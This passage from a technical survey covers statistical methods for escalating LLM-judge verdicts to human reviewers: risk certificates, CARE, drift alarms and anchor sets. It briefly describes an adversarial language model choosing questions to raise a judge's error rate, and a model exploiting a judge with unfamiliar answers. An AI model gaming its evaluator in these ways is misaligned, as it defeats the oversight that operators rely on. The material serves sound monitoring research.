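This penalty tends to make the system stricter than the limit requires. In the running example, the middle band has 12% errors, so accepting it incurs a higher penalty than escalating, which is set at 10%. On a long stream, the best threshold therefore accepts only the high band and automates 50% of items, although accepting both bands would automate 80% and still meet the limit.

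Lee and colleagues tested the method against a language model that was shown the system's past decisions and chose questions to raise the system's error rate. At first the model asked only hard questions, so the system abstained more. The model then mixed in questions on which the confidence score was misleading. Selective risk still stayed within the 20% limit over 15,000 questions.

The guarantee covers only the average over the stream. In tests that mixed two datasets under a 10% limit on selective risk, the risk was about 5% to 7% on the easier dataset and 16% to 21% on the harder one, whatever the mix. An operator whose customers send different kinds of items could therefore meet the limit overall while exceeding it for one customer throughout.

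### The same conversion with escalated items

ExAUL does not fit a judge whose human labels come from escalations. But the conversion from regret to selective risk works with any kind of feedback, and random audits can supply the missing labels. None of these papers analyses this combination, though the standard argument for exponential weights covers it.

Let $p_t$ be the probability that item $t$ goes to a human, whether through the randomly drawn threshold or through an audit, and let $o_t$ be 1 if it does. With $w_t=1$ for a disagreement, escalating costs $\alpha-w_t$ more than accepting. The system estimates this difference by

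$$\frac{o_t}{p_t}(\alpha-w_t)$$

and charges it to every threshold that would escalate the item. A small $p_t$ makes the estimate noisy, but the thresholds that receive it then also have little total probability of being drawn. The two effects cancel, and expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln|M|}$.

OCPQ has the slower rate because its queries earn no reward, so each one loses up to a full unit. For a judge, the loss from an audit is no greater than from an ordinary escalation, and ordinary escalations also supply labels.

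With a 10% error limit, six thresholds, a million items and an audit rate of about 0.13%, the expected number of accepted errors exceeds 10% of the expected number of accepted verdicts by at most about 2,540. If the system accepts half the items, that excess is at most about 0.5% of the accepted verdicts.

Because this guarantee covers only a long-run average, it permits long runs of errors. Suppose the judge is right on the first 500,000 items and wrong on every item after that, with the same high confidence throughout. The system would accept roughly 55,000 wrong verdicts before it switched to escalation, which would take about 55 days at 1,000 items a day.

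### Whether worst-case rates are too pessimistic

The worst-case figures are too pessimistic as predictions of ordinary performance, because most operators do not face an opponent who designs the stream to defeat them, and disagreement rates usually stay about the same for a while. On a stable stream, the best betting test needs about 542 labels on average to certify the high and middle bands, whether the system then processes 10,000 items or a million. The experiments with OCPQ also ended far above the bound.

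But limited information makes the problem harder even without an opponent, because Gangrade and colleagues' lower bound also applies to stable streams. The bound relies on an error rate so low that the available labels barely reveal it. An operator whose error rates are well away from the limit has an easier problem, but learns this only from labels, and it stays true only while the stream is stable.

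An adaptive opponent is also realistic when the judge supplies the reward for training another model. The theorems of Gangrade and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues apply in that setting, but those for OCPQ do not.

The audit rates that minimise regret are a worse guide than the bounds. They are low because regret compares the system with a single threshold for the whole stream, so finding that threshold slowly adds little to average regret. At an audit rate of 0.13%, a system that accepts 800 items a day audits about one a day. If disagreement in the middle band rose from 12% to 30%, the operator would wait months for enough audits to notice. An operator who cares about the risk this month should keep the audit rate well above the rate that minimises long-run regret.

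## Improving the judge with the labels that certify it

The methods so far change only the threshold. But an operator can also use human labels on wrong verdicts to see where the judge fails and correct similar verdicts in future. This could save more human work than improving the threshold. However, the operator needs the same labels to show that accepted verdicts are safe.

### How a correction spoils the evidence

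In an extreme case, the operator stores the 500 calibration items with their human labels and lets the judge look up the answers. The judge then makes no errors on the 400 accepted calibration items. The exact upper bound on selective risk falls from 9.5% to 0.75%, even though the judge is wrong as often as before on new items.

Revising a prompt to fit the labels has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose an operator tests 20 prompts on the same 400 labels, and every prompt has a true selective risk just over 10%. Each prompt has about a 3.6% chance of passing. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 52%. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

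*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a loop of this kind. Developers revise the judge where its agreement with experts is lowest and score it again on the same reference set. They stop when agreement matches the level between humans or no longer improves. A person reviews every revision, which probably catches some bad ones but doesn't make the final score unbiased.

Correcting a judge can still be worthwhile. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) uses a judge to train an AI facilitator for group discussions. Under the judge's first instructions, the facilitator learned to intervene at fixed intervals, which no human annotator had endorsed. The developers studied where the judge and annotators disagreed, then rewrote the instructions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, rose from 0.29 to 0.70. The 0.70 comes from 50 decision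 points and is probably too high if the developers had studied those same points.

A correction also changes which verdicts pass the threshold. Suppose a revision leaves every verdict the same but makes the judge more confident, so that half of the low band now passes the unchanged threshold of 0.75. The system then accepts 900 items a day with 91 errors, and selective risk rises from 7% to 10.1%.

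### Splitting the labels

The simplest answer is to use some labels only for correcting the judge and the rest only for calibration. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) splits 30 annotated samples this way, using 20 to build examples for the judge's prompt and the other 10 to test it. The judge's average alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The test is fair, but ten labels are too few to certify a threshold at a 10% limit, which requires at least 29 labels with no disagreements.

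Calibration is worse when it gets fewer labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the median share of items escalated fell from 32% to 13% as the calibration sample grew from 96 to 384, and risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured when it is worth splitting the labels between training and calibration. They studied models that answer questions about medical images, and improved the models' confidence scores rather than their answers. The scores came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether its answer is right. They compared two methods. The first used all the labels to calibrate the threshold of a probe trained on ordinary photographs. The second trained a new probe on half the labels and calibrated it on the other half.

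With 1,000 labelled questions and a 20% limit on selective risk, splitting the labels raised the share of accepted answers from 6.8% to 37.6% on the SLAKE dataset. Five models of very different accuracy shared one threshold in this test. For a single good model, splitting could lower the share. With 500 labels, the system could accept 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers if all the labels went to the threshold, but only 5.1% if half went to a new probe. The old probe already worked well for this model, and the split left only 250 labels to certify the new one.

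Using fewer labels for training than for certification sometimes helps. With 500 labels across the five models, training on a quarter of them certified a threshold in four of five random draws, compared with two of five for an even split. At a 5% limit, neither split certified a threshold. Another language model supplied the correctness labels, so these results do not measure agreement with people.

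Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that a site can compare the two approaches because both use the same labels. But picking the better result gives two chances for a false pass, so each approach should get half of $\delta$.

Splitting the labels between improving the judge and testing it is easier when new labels keep arriving. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes a system in which human audits keep renewing the reference sets used to test each revision of the judge. For the test to be fair, the operator has to retire a label from the reference set once it has influenced a revision.

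### Testing before learning

Labels that arrive one at a time can both improve the judge and certify it if the operator tests the judge on each label before learning from it, as Khosravi and Huo do. However, the evidence then covers the whole series of judges, not the latest one alone. If 50 versions pass their tests and the 51st is worse, the evidence from the earlier versions still counts in its favour. One bad revision is therefore enough to violate Khosravi and Huo's assumption that a safe threshold stays safe until the next restart.

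### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting uses every label both to fit the correction and to test it, without relying on the order in which labels arrive. The operator divides the labels into $K$ groups, called folds, fits $K$ versions of the correction, each without one fold, and tests each version on the fold it left out. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents this as a compromise between split calibration, which fits one model but uses labels inefficiently, and full conformal prediction, which needs a very large number of fits.

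The guarantee is weaker because the version in use is fitted to all the labels, so it isn't one of the $K$ versions tested. In the jackknife+, which puts one label in each fold, the error rate is usually close to the target $\alpha$. But *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the worst-case guarantee is only $2\alpha$. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes CV+, which uses larger folds so that fewer fits are needed.

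Ordinary cross-fitting also assumes exchangeable labels. Escalated items are harder than typical future items, so an operator who uses their labels has to weight them.

### The correction in CARE

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines cross-fitting with such weights in a method called CARE (calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation). CARE applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether the first of two responses is better.

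Let $p_A(x)$ be the probability that the judge gives to "yes" on item $x$, and $p_H(x)$ the probability that a human would say yes. CARE learns the difference between them on a transformed scale,

$$r(x)=g(p_H(x))-g(p_A(x)),$$

where $g$ stretches probabilities onto the whole number line. It models $r$ as a Gaussian process, which treats the differences at similar items as correlated. One label therefore changes the correction for similar items too. The model also learns a general bias and how far to trust the judge's own confidence.

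If $g$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$, the corrected probability is

$$p_t(x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(p_A(x))+m_t(x)}{\sqrt{1+v_t(x)}}\right),$$

where $m_t(x)$ is the expected difference and $v_t(x)$ its variance. The corrected confidence is the larger of $p_t(x)$ and $1-p_t(x)$.

For example, suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.90 and the difference has mean 0 and variance 1. The uncertainty alone lowers the probability to 0.82. If a human then says no, the probability falls to 0.58 for an identical item and to 0.71 for an item whose difference has a correlation of 0.5 with this one's. It stays at 0.82 for an unrelated item.

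### Held-out models, weights and the local threshold

CARE also fits $K$ corrections, each leaving out one fold, and tests each correction on a designated item from the fold it left out. The score is 0 if the corrected verdict is right and equals the verdict's confidence if it is wrong, so more confident mistakes get higher scores.

The weight of a held-out item is the probability that it, rather than the current item, would be the newest in the stream, given the logged pattern of queries. To calculate it, CARE swaps items in the log, reruns the learning and the query rule on the altered history, and computes how likely the rule would be to make the same decisions. If the rule had always queried item $x$ with a fixed probability $\pi(x)$, the weights would be proportional to $1/\pi(x)$, as in inverse-propensity weighting.

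If the rule would never have queried an item like the current one, that item could not have taken the place of any labelled item. CARE then gives past labels no weight and has to escalate the item. Random queries avoid this by giving every item some chance of being labelled.

The threshold for an item combines the held-out scores with a margin:

$$\lambda_t(x)=Q_t(x)+\gamma_t(x).$$

$Q_t(x)$ is a weighted quantile of the scores of the held-out models that agree with the current verdict. Agreeing models with scores at or below $Q_t(x)$ hold at least $1-\epsilon/2$ of the total weight, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted risk. If the agreeing models together hold less weight than that, the threshold is infinite and CARE escalates. The margin $\gamma_t(x)$ is how much the main model's confidence exceeds that of the least confident agreeing model.

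Suppose the main model's confidence is 0.93, the least confident agreeing model's is 0.88, and the quantile is 0.86. The threshold is then 0.91, so CARE accepts the verdict. On an item where the held-out models disagree more, the same confidence might not be enough.

### Why some labels have to wait

CARE escalates an item if a random draw selects it or if its confidence is at or below the threshold. An acquisition rule sets the probability that the draw selects the item. CARE refits everything at checkpoints, and between them only labels from random draws update the system.

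CARE can replay the acquisition rule on an altered history because the rule doesn't depend on the threshold. If threshold escalations also updated the system at once, each replay would need the threshold at every past step. Calculating those thresholds would require weights, and the weights would require further replays, so the amount of computation could grow exponentially.

When the threshold escalates an item, the human label therefore settles that item immediately but is not used for updates until the next checkpoint. If the running example used random draws at a 5% rate, about 50 labels a day would update the corrections immediately, and the other 190 would not be used for updates until the checkpoint. Even the 50 would join the held-out calibration items only at the checkpoint.

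### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues assume that items are independent draws from one fixed source and that human labels are correct. Let $\mathcal C_{t,\epsilon}(X_t)$ be the set of labels that the weighted test does not rule out for item $X_t$, and $Y_t$ the human label. Their theorem states that for any time $t$, at a checkpoint or between checkpoints, and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(Y_t\notin\mathcal C_{t,\epsilon}(X_t))\le\epsilon .$$

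A corollary gives the same bound for the final decision $\hat Y_t$, which comes from the human if CARE escalates the item:

$$P(\hat Y_t\ne Y_t)\le\epsilon .$$

The Gaussian process does not have to model human preferences well, because a poor correction should lead to more escalation rather than more risk. But the fitting procedure at a checkpoint must give the same result regardless of the order of the labels.

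The use of $\epsilon/2$ in the threshold makes up for the factor of two in cross-fitting. The proof compares the held-out items and the current one in pairs, each time using a model fitted without either. An item is "strange" if it scores higher than opponents with at least $1-\epsilon/2$ of the total weight. Let $u$ be the total weight of the strange items. They can win at most half of the comparisons among themselves and at most all of those against other items, so

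$$u(1-\epsilon/2)\le \tfrac12u^2+u(1-u),$$

which gives $u\le\epsilon$. The test rules out the correct label only if the current item is strange.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as "risk control at every time step". In the terms used earlier, this is an averaged guarantee on overall risk that holds at each time separately. It is not anytime-valid, because the risk averaged over possible streams can stay at 5% even if nearly every stream exceeds 5% at some point.

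### The experiments with CARE

The experiments used four datasets and ten random seeds:

- nuPlan, driving scenarios in which the system predicts near-collisions;
- HateBench, text that may be hate speech;
- iSafetyBench, videos of workplaces that may show a hazard;
- ASIMOV, instructions that a robot may or may not be able to carry out safely.

One baseline, selective escalation, adapts the method of Jung and colleagues by calibrating the model's raw confidence without correcting it. Another, static CARE, corrects and calibrates on an initial set of labels and then stops learning. Query rates include these initial labels, which cover 20% of the stream for nuPlan and ASIMOV and 10% for the other two. All results below are for a 5% target. The last column is CARE's overall risk divided by the share of items it accepted.

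| Dataset | Selective escalation, queries | Static CARE, queries | CARE, queries | CARE, overall risk | CARE, selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 50.3% | 45.8% | 26.6% | 4.36% | 5.9% |
| HateBench (Perspective detector) | 54.0% | 28.3% | 21.5% | 3.71% | 4.7% |
| iSafetyBench | 57.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 3.79% | 4.8% |
| ASIMOV | 90.5% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 4.76% | 9.7% |

On ASIMOV, almost one accepted verdict in ten was wrong even though the system met its 5% target for overall risk.

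Continued learning accounts for most of the reduction on nuPlan but adds little on iSafetyBench, where static CARE already achieves most of it. On nuPlan, CARE sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 items to the reference and 25.6% of the last 1,000, while the corrected model's error rate fell from 13.1% to 8.6%.

The comparison on iSafetyBench also depends on how confidence is measured. The figures in the table come from asking the model separately whether it is confident, which produces overconfident scores. When confidence is calculated from the probability of the model's original answer, selective escalation has a query rate of 35.1% and CARE 24.8%. This reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 10.

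On HateBench, Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors with raw error rates from 14.5% to 44.7%. CARE's query rates ranged from 15.6% to 30.2%, 49% to 66% lower than those of selective escalation and 26% to 48% lower than those of a baseline that fits a linear correction and calibrates on separate labels. The second comparison is evidence for sharing labels over splitting them, but the two methods also use different corrections. Average overall risk ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so CARE slightly exceeded its 5% target with at least one detector.

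The experiments do not test the theorem's procedure exactly. Zhang and colleagues queried only threshold escalations, omitted the separate random draws, and approximated the replays. The proof gives the current item its own weight, so with equal weights and a 5% target, CARE can accept a verdict only with at least 39 held-out models. The experiments used between 5 and 24, so the implementation probably departs from the proof here too.

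The "human" labels are benchmark references. They come from a more detailed simulation for nuPlan, published human annotations for HateBench, and the dataset's categories for iSafetyBench. Only some of the ASIMOV references come from human annotators. No reviewer answered queries during the experiments, so the results do not show how CARE performs when reviewers are tired, inconsistent or mistaken.

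### Judges that rewrite their own instructions

A judge can also change without any human labels. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) let a judge revise its instructions while it evaluates. In their method, Learning While Evaluating, the model uses a general prompt to write specific instructions for each comparison. It criticises its own work after each verdict and rewrites the general prompt after every four comparisons.

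A selective version first judges every pair in both orders with a fixed prompt, then uses the evolving prompt only on pairs whose two verdicts conflict. This costs 3.9 times as much as judging once with the fixed prompt, compared with 10.9 times for the full method.

Jwa and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of answers to questions about images. On VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose from 62.9% with the fixed prompt to 74.5% with the full method and 67.6% with the selective one. On Multimodal RewardBench, the selective method raised accuracy from 80.8% to 83.6%, but the full method lowered it slightly, to 79.9%. An operator would need labels to tell whether a method had raised or lowered accuracy.

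The selective method also made the judge more consistent, but this included being consistently wrong on more pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose from 86.3% to 94.7%, while the share with two correct verdicts rose from 74.7% to 80.8%. The share that the judge got wrong both times therefore rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect these consistent errors.

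This matters for escalation because many confidence scores, including the one in SCOPE, treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of certainty. In a system that accepted every consistent verdict, revising the prompt would raise the overall risk on this benchmark from 11.6% to 13.9% and the selective risk from 13.4% to 14.7%, even though the judge had become more accurate. A threshold calibrated on the original prompt has no guarantee under the revised one. The operator could freeze the prompt after a learning period and calibrate the threshold on labels collected afterwards.

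## Changes in the stream, the judge and the human labels during deployment

The system can change during deployment even if the judge's prompt stays fixed. A provider can update the model behind the judge without notice, new customers can bring new kinds of items, and reviewers can change their view of what a good answer is. Any of these changes can make a certified threshold unsafe, and the test that certified it may take weeks to detect the change.

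### What a passed test shows

Passing a betting test shows only that the threshold was safe at some time so far. This is enough on a stable stream, because a threshold that was safe once is always safe. On a changing stream, a threshold that was safe in March may be unsafe in June, so a pass does not show that it is safe now.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore reverse the hypotheses when the source may change. Their null hypothesis is that the risk is within the limit at every time, and they look for evidence against it. Rejecting it shows only that the threshold was unsafe at some time, and the risk may have fallen back within the limit since. But acting on an outdated alarm only causes some needless escalation, which is less harmful than the wrong verdicts caused by relying on an outdated certificate of safety.

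Suppose the system in the running example accepts the high and middle bands at a selective risk of 7%, with a 10% limit and 40 audits a day. With the best fixed bet, the money typically grows from 1 to over 400 million in 90 days. Disagreement in the middle band then rises from 12% to 30%, which raises selective risk to 13.75%. The money now shrinks by about 2% per audit, but it takes about 814 audits, or 20 days, to fall below 20. In that time the system accepts about 15,500 verdicts, of which 2,100 are wrong. Every further 30 days before the change adds about 8 days to the delay.

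Certificates are permanent in the single-period algorithm that Khosravi and Huo describe as their deployed version, so the system would keep using the unsafe threshold indefinitely.

### Restarts, expiry dates and drift budgets

The operator can limit the influence of old evidence in several ways. The costs below are first-order estimates for the high and middle bands together.

| Remedy | Assumption | Cost in the running example |
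|---|---|---|
| Restart all tests every month | A safe threshold stays safe until the next restart | 1.4 days of full escalation in the first month, 2.5 in the twelfth |
| Let each certificate expire after 30 days | The threshold stays safe until its certificate expires | About 25 days of audits at a 5% rate to renew it |
| Declare a drift budget of one percentage point | The risk never drifts by more than the budget | About 2.25 times as many labels |
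| Run an alarm | Audits continue | False alarms, and wrong verdicts before a true alarm |

Each restart in Khosravi and Huo's method resets the money for every threshold to 1. To keep the total failure probability at $\delta$ over an unlimited number of periods, they allow each threshold in period $j$ a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2mj^2)$, where $m$ is the number of thresholds. With 15 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the money for a threshold has to reach about 490 in the first period and 71,000 in the twelfth.

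They recommend restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds for moderate drift, and every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. Since regaining the certificates can take up to 400 rounds, the shortest periods could end before the system had certified anything. In the running example, even the best bet needs about 1,400 items, so restarting every 1,000 would leave the system escalating nearly everything.

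Expiring certificates avoid the bursts of full escalation, because the operator can run the next test on audits while the current certificate is still valid. To keep the total failure probability of twelve certificates a year at 5%, the money in each test must reach 240, which takes about 990 labels. At 40 audits a day, a 30-day certificate would often expire before its replacement was ready. Auditing 20% of items instead would shorten the average renewal to about six days.

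The test can use only the safety margin minus the drift budget, and Khosravi and Huo's bound on certification time is inversely proportional to the square of that difference. With a margin of three percentage points, a budget of one point multiplies the bound by 2.25, and a budget of two multiplies it by nine. They advise starting with a budget of zero and increasing it when an estimate of drift grows too large, but their theorem covers only budgets that were large enough from the start.

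### Alarms on the running average

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) builds an alarm from two bounds. Before deployment, the operator uses labelled data to compute an upper bound on the model's error rate. During deployment, the operator maintains a lower confidence sequence for the error rate on new items. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the two bounds fail with probabilities $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. An operator with a fixed limit on the error rate, such as 10%, can use that limit in place of the upper bound and the tolerance.

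This alarm responds to harm, whereas many drift detectors respond to any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested different alterations to images of handwritten digits. Only one, shifting and distorting the digits, consistently worsened the performance of a network trained on clean images, although it looked fairly harmless to the eye.

The confidence sequences from betting assume a constant error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle a drifting rate with an empirical-Bernstein bound, which adapts to the variance of the losses and covers the average of the changing rates since monitoring began. That average responds slowly. If the selective risk is 7% for 90 days and then rises to 13.75%, the average takes another 72 days to exceed 10%, even for an operator who knows every human label.

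### Alarms on the current risk

Timans and colleagues test the risk at each item instead of the average risk. Each audit multiplies the money by $1+b(w-\alpha)$, where $b$ is the bet and $w$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. If selective risk rises to 13.75%, the best bet is about 0.42. A disagreement then multiplies the money by 1.375, and an agreement by 0.958.

The money starts at 1 and takes about 423 labels to reach 20. At 40 audits a day, that is about 11 days. In that time the judge gives roughly 8,500 verdicts above the threshold, and the system uses 8,000 of them without human review. The table repeats the calculation for other increases.

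| Selective risk after the change | Labels until the alarm | Days at a 5% audit rate | Errors beyond the 10% limit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5,550 | 139 | 1,050 |
| 13.75% | 423 | 11 | 300 |
| 20% | 67 | 1.7 | 130 |

Small increases in risk do more total damage because they go unnoticed for much longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected detection delay is longer for smaller increases.

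These delays are optimistic because they were calculated for an operator who correctly guessed the new risk when choosing the bet, and for a test that began on the day of the change, with no earlier evidence to overcome. If the test had already run for 90 days at a risk of 7% with the same bet, it would have lost nearly all its money, and the alarm would take about 230 days. Timans and colleagues' bound on the delay also grows with the time before the change.

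Their betting rule avoids these losses by betting nothing while the observed error rate is below the limit. If that rate is calculated from all past labels, it again takes 72 days to pass 10%, so they use a sliding window of recent labels. Using the window only to set the bet preserves the false-alarm guarantee. If the operator also drops old factors from the money, the guarantee no longer follows from Ville's inequality, which applies to a product with a fixed starting point.

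Timans and colleagues compared methods for monitoring the error rate of a satellite-image classifier, which was trained on 11 years of data and tested on the following five. The error rate dipped in the second test year and then rose sharply. Among the methods designed to control false alarms, their betting test had the shortest detection delays. A simple running average raised alarms too early for some thresholds.

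The operator can also start a new test at every label and raise the alarm when any test rejects. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\delta$ labels. With $\delta=0.05$, this guarantees only 20 labels, or half a day at 40 audits a day. To guarantee an average of a year, the operator has to raise the required money from 20 to 14,600. Detecting the rise to 13.75% then takes about 34 days, or about 10 days with a 20% audit rate and the same one-year guarantee.

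When the alarm goes off, it is safer to escalate everything and certify again than to switch to a stricter threshold whose own alarm is still silent. That alarm may be silent only because there are too few labels, and Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee applies to each threshold separately, not to one the operator selects along the way. If the high band still has 4% disagreement, full escalation takes about a quarter of a day to provide the 118 labels needed to certify again.

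### Filling in missing labels with predictions

A second model can guess the human's answer on the accepted verdicts that nobody audits. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add such guesses to the alarm on the running average. At each step they estimate the risk by

$$\hat R=\bar\ell_{\text{labelled}}+\eta\,\big(\bar s_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar s_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

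where $\bar\ell$ is the average true loss, $\bar s$ is the average loss according to the second model, and $\eta$ controls how much the guesses count. Like the predictions that Xu and colleagues use to save audits, the guesses cannot bias the estimate, provided that $\eta$ depends only on past data and every step includes at least one true label.

The best $\eta$ depends on how strongly the guessed losses correlate with the real ones. For a judge with 40 audits and 760 unaudited verdicts a day, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 24%, and a correlation of 0.3 by about 9%. If the guesses came from a second model that makes the same mistakes as the judge, they would correlate weakly with the real losses on the errors that matter. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the guesses would save few labels.

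In the experiment with a language model, each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions. The questions became much harder at step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model, the alarm came at step 450. These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which makes every alarm faster. In a test with images, an alternative that used no true labels never raised the alarm.

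### Anchors that isolate the judge

An alarm on audited verdicts shows that the judge and the humans disagree too often, but not why. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a company monitors a product with a strong AI judge and treats the judge's scores as the truth. If the scores fall, the product may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter.

Li's solution is a set of anchors, items that humans scored before monitoring began. The items and their human scores never change. At regular intervals, the current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human score. New products or users cannot affect this gap, so a lasting change in its average must come from the judge.

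A betting test compares the gap with its average under the original judge. It runs separately for each scoring criterion and in both directions, since a judge can become stricter or more lenient. With five criteria and a false-alarm probability of 10%, any of the ten tests raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. A separate main test checks for falling scores on the product itself.

The attribution rule combines the two alarms through a guard window of $W$ items:

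- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor test raises an alarm before the main one, or within $W$ items after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not follow within $W$ items, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the main test may raise an alarm before the anchor test does. A wider window gives the anchor test more time to detect a change in the judge, but delays the conclusion when the product is what changed. If only the product has changed, the probability of wrongly attributing the drop in scores to the judge is at most the anchor test's false-alarm probability for any $W$.

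### Results with anchors

Li tested the method on ratings of chat answers (HelpSteer2) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The main setup used 200 anchors and scored one after every five items.

In one test, a different version of the Gemini model replaced the original judge. Using the anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on TL;DR. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never misclassified the change as a change in the product, but Li points out that this was partly guaranteed, because the new judge was more lenient and the main test responds only to falling scores.

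A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product's scores. On HelpSteer2, the rule identified the judge as the cause in 91 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, and in 110 of 120 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt had a larger effect, the rule identified the judge in all 120 runs in the results table (the number of runs is given as 240 in the text).

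In half of these runs, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct answer there, arguing that nobody can trust the main alarm once the judge has changed. An operator who received that verdict would still have to check the product.

Li also applied a common industry method to the same anchor scores, a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams for HelpSteer2 and 67% for TL;DR, compared with 3% for the betting test. A classical detector tuned on 60 drift-free streams had false alarm rates of 8% for HelpSteer2 and 3% for TL;DR, but detected the new judge version in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

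Using too few anchors can be worse than using none. In a HelpSteer2 test where only the judge changed, becoming artificially stricter, the rule with 50 anchors and slow rescoring wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. An operator might then have withdrawn a product that had nothing wrong with it.

### What frozen anchors miss

In an escalation system, humans provide the true labels, and anchors help explain an alarm from the audits. If the judge always gives the same output for the same item, the operator doesn't need a test. They can run the judge on all the anchors every day and compare its verdicts and confidence scores with the stored ones. This would reveal most updates to the judge within a day, without any new human labels.

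Anchors cannot be used to certify a threshold. If 160 of 200 anchors are above the threshold, the measured selective risk has a standard error of about two percentage points. Scoring the same anchors repeatedly would not reduce this error, because it comes from which items were chosen as anchors.

Frozen anchors also can't be used to measure how the judge performs on new kinds of items. If a customer starts to send legal questions and the anchors contain none, the judge can fail on every one of them while the anchor gap stays the same. The gap can also miss a model that learns to exploit the judge with answers unlike any in the anchor set. Even a change in the judge can be hard to detect if it affects only one topic, because Li's test pools all the anchors, so a shift of 0.2 on a tenth of them moves the average by only 0.02.

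Comparing the judge's verdicts with the stored anchor labels also fails to reveal changes in human standards. In the running scenario, reviewers start to prefer shorter answers, but the judge's verdicts on the anchors stay the same and the stored labels still reflect the old preference. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time so that they match the current standard.

Relabeling old anchors can also test whether the reviewers' standards have shifted. When disagreement in the middle band rises from 12% to 30% on the same items with the same judge, at least 18% of the human labels must have changed. Suppose reviewers normally change their answer on 10% of items they see twice. Among 100 middle-band anchors, the operator would then expect about 10 changed labels without a shift in standards and about 24 with this shift. That difference is clear with 100 labels, but the operator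 has to measure the normal rate of changed answers beforehand.

If neither the judge nor the reviewers have changed on the anchors, an alarm from the audits most likely comes from new items.

### Late labels

Betting tests work with late labels only if the delay does not depend on the label. Podkopaev and Ramdas, for example, allow labels to arrive late or in batches. In human review, the delay often does depend on the label, because a reviewer who disagrees with the judge may take longer or ask a colleague.

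Suppose the true selective risk is 13.75%, and human labels that agree with the judge arrive the same day, while those that disagree take a week. For the first week, every label received is an agreement. With a bet of 1/3, the test's wealth reaches 20 after 92 of these labels, and the test certifies an unsafe threshold in under three days.

The operator can prevent this by processing labels in the order the items arrived and waiting for any that are missing. If waiting takes too long, they can count an overdue audit as a disagreement when certifying a threshold. For an alarm, they should count it as an agreement instead, which delays the alarm but doesn't make a false alarm more likely.

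Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need this condition if the delay is fixed. With any method, the system keeps using the old threshold until the labels arrive. A three-day delay adds about 2,300 accepted verdicts to every detection time above.

### Reviewers who disagree or change

The guarantees apply to a reviewer drawn at random from the pool, so it matters which reviewers do the audits. Suppose one reviewer disagrees with the judge on 3% of accepted verdicts and another on 11%. If they share the audits equally, the measured risk is 7%. If the first one leaves, the measured risk rises to 11% and exceeds the limit, even though neither reviewer has changed how they label. The operator should assign audits at random and give some items to two reviewers to reveal such differences.

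Reviewer mistakes that are independent of the judge usually raise the measured risk. If the judge's true selective risk is 7% and reviewers mislabel 1% of items, the measured risk is 7.9%. If they grow tired and mislabel 5%, it is 11.3%. A certificate based on such labels is still safe, because the true risk is lower than the measured one, but an alarm may go off when the judge is fine. Mistakes are more dangerous when reviewers wrongly agree with the judge, because they hide its errors. Khosravi and Huo leave imperfect verifiers as an open problem.

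| Method | Late labels | Random disagreement among reviewers | Shifting standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time calibration | Covered if calibration waits for all labels | Covered | Not covered |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A fixed delay permits more errors | Covered | Covered on average over the stream |
| Betting certificates | Covered if the delay is unrelated to the label | Covered | Covered only while safe thresholds stay safe |
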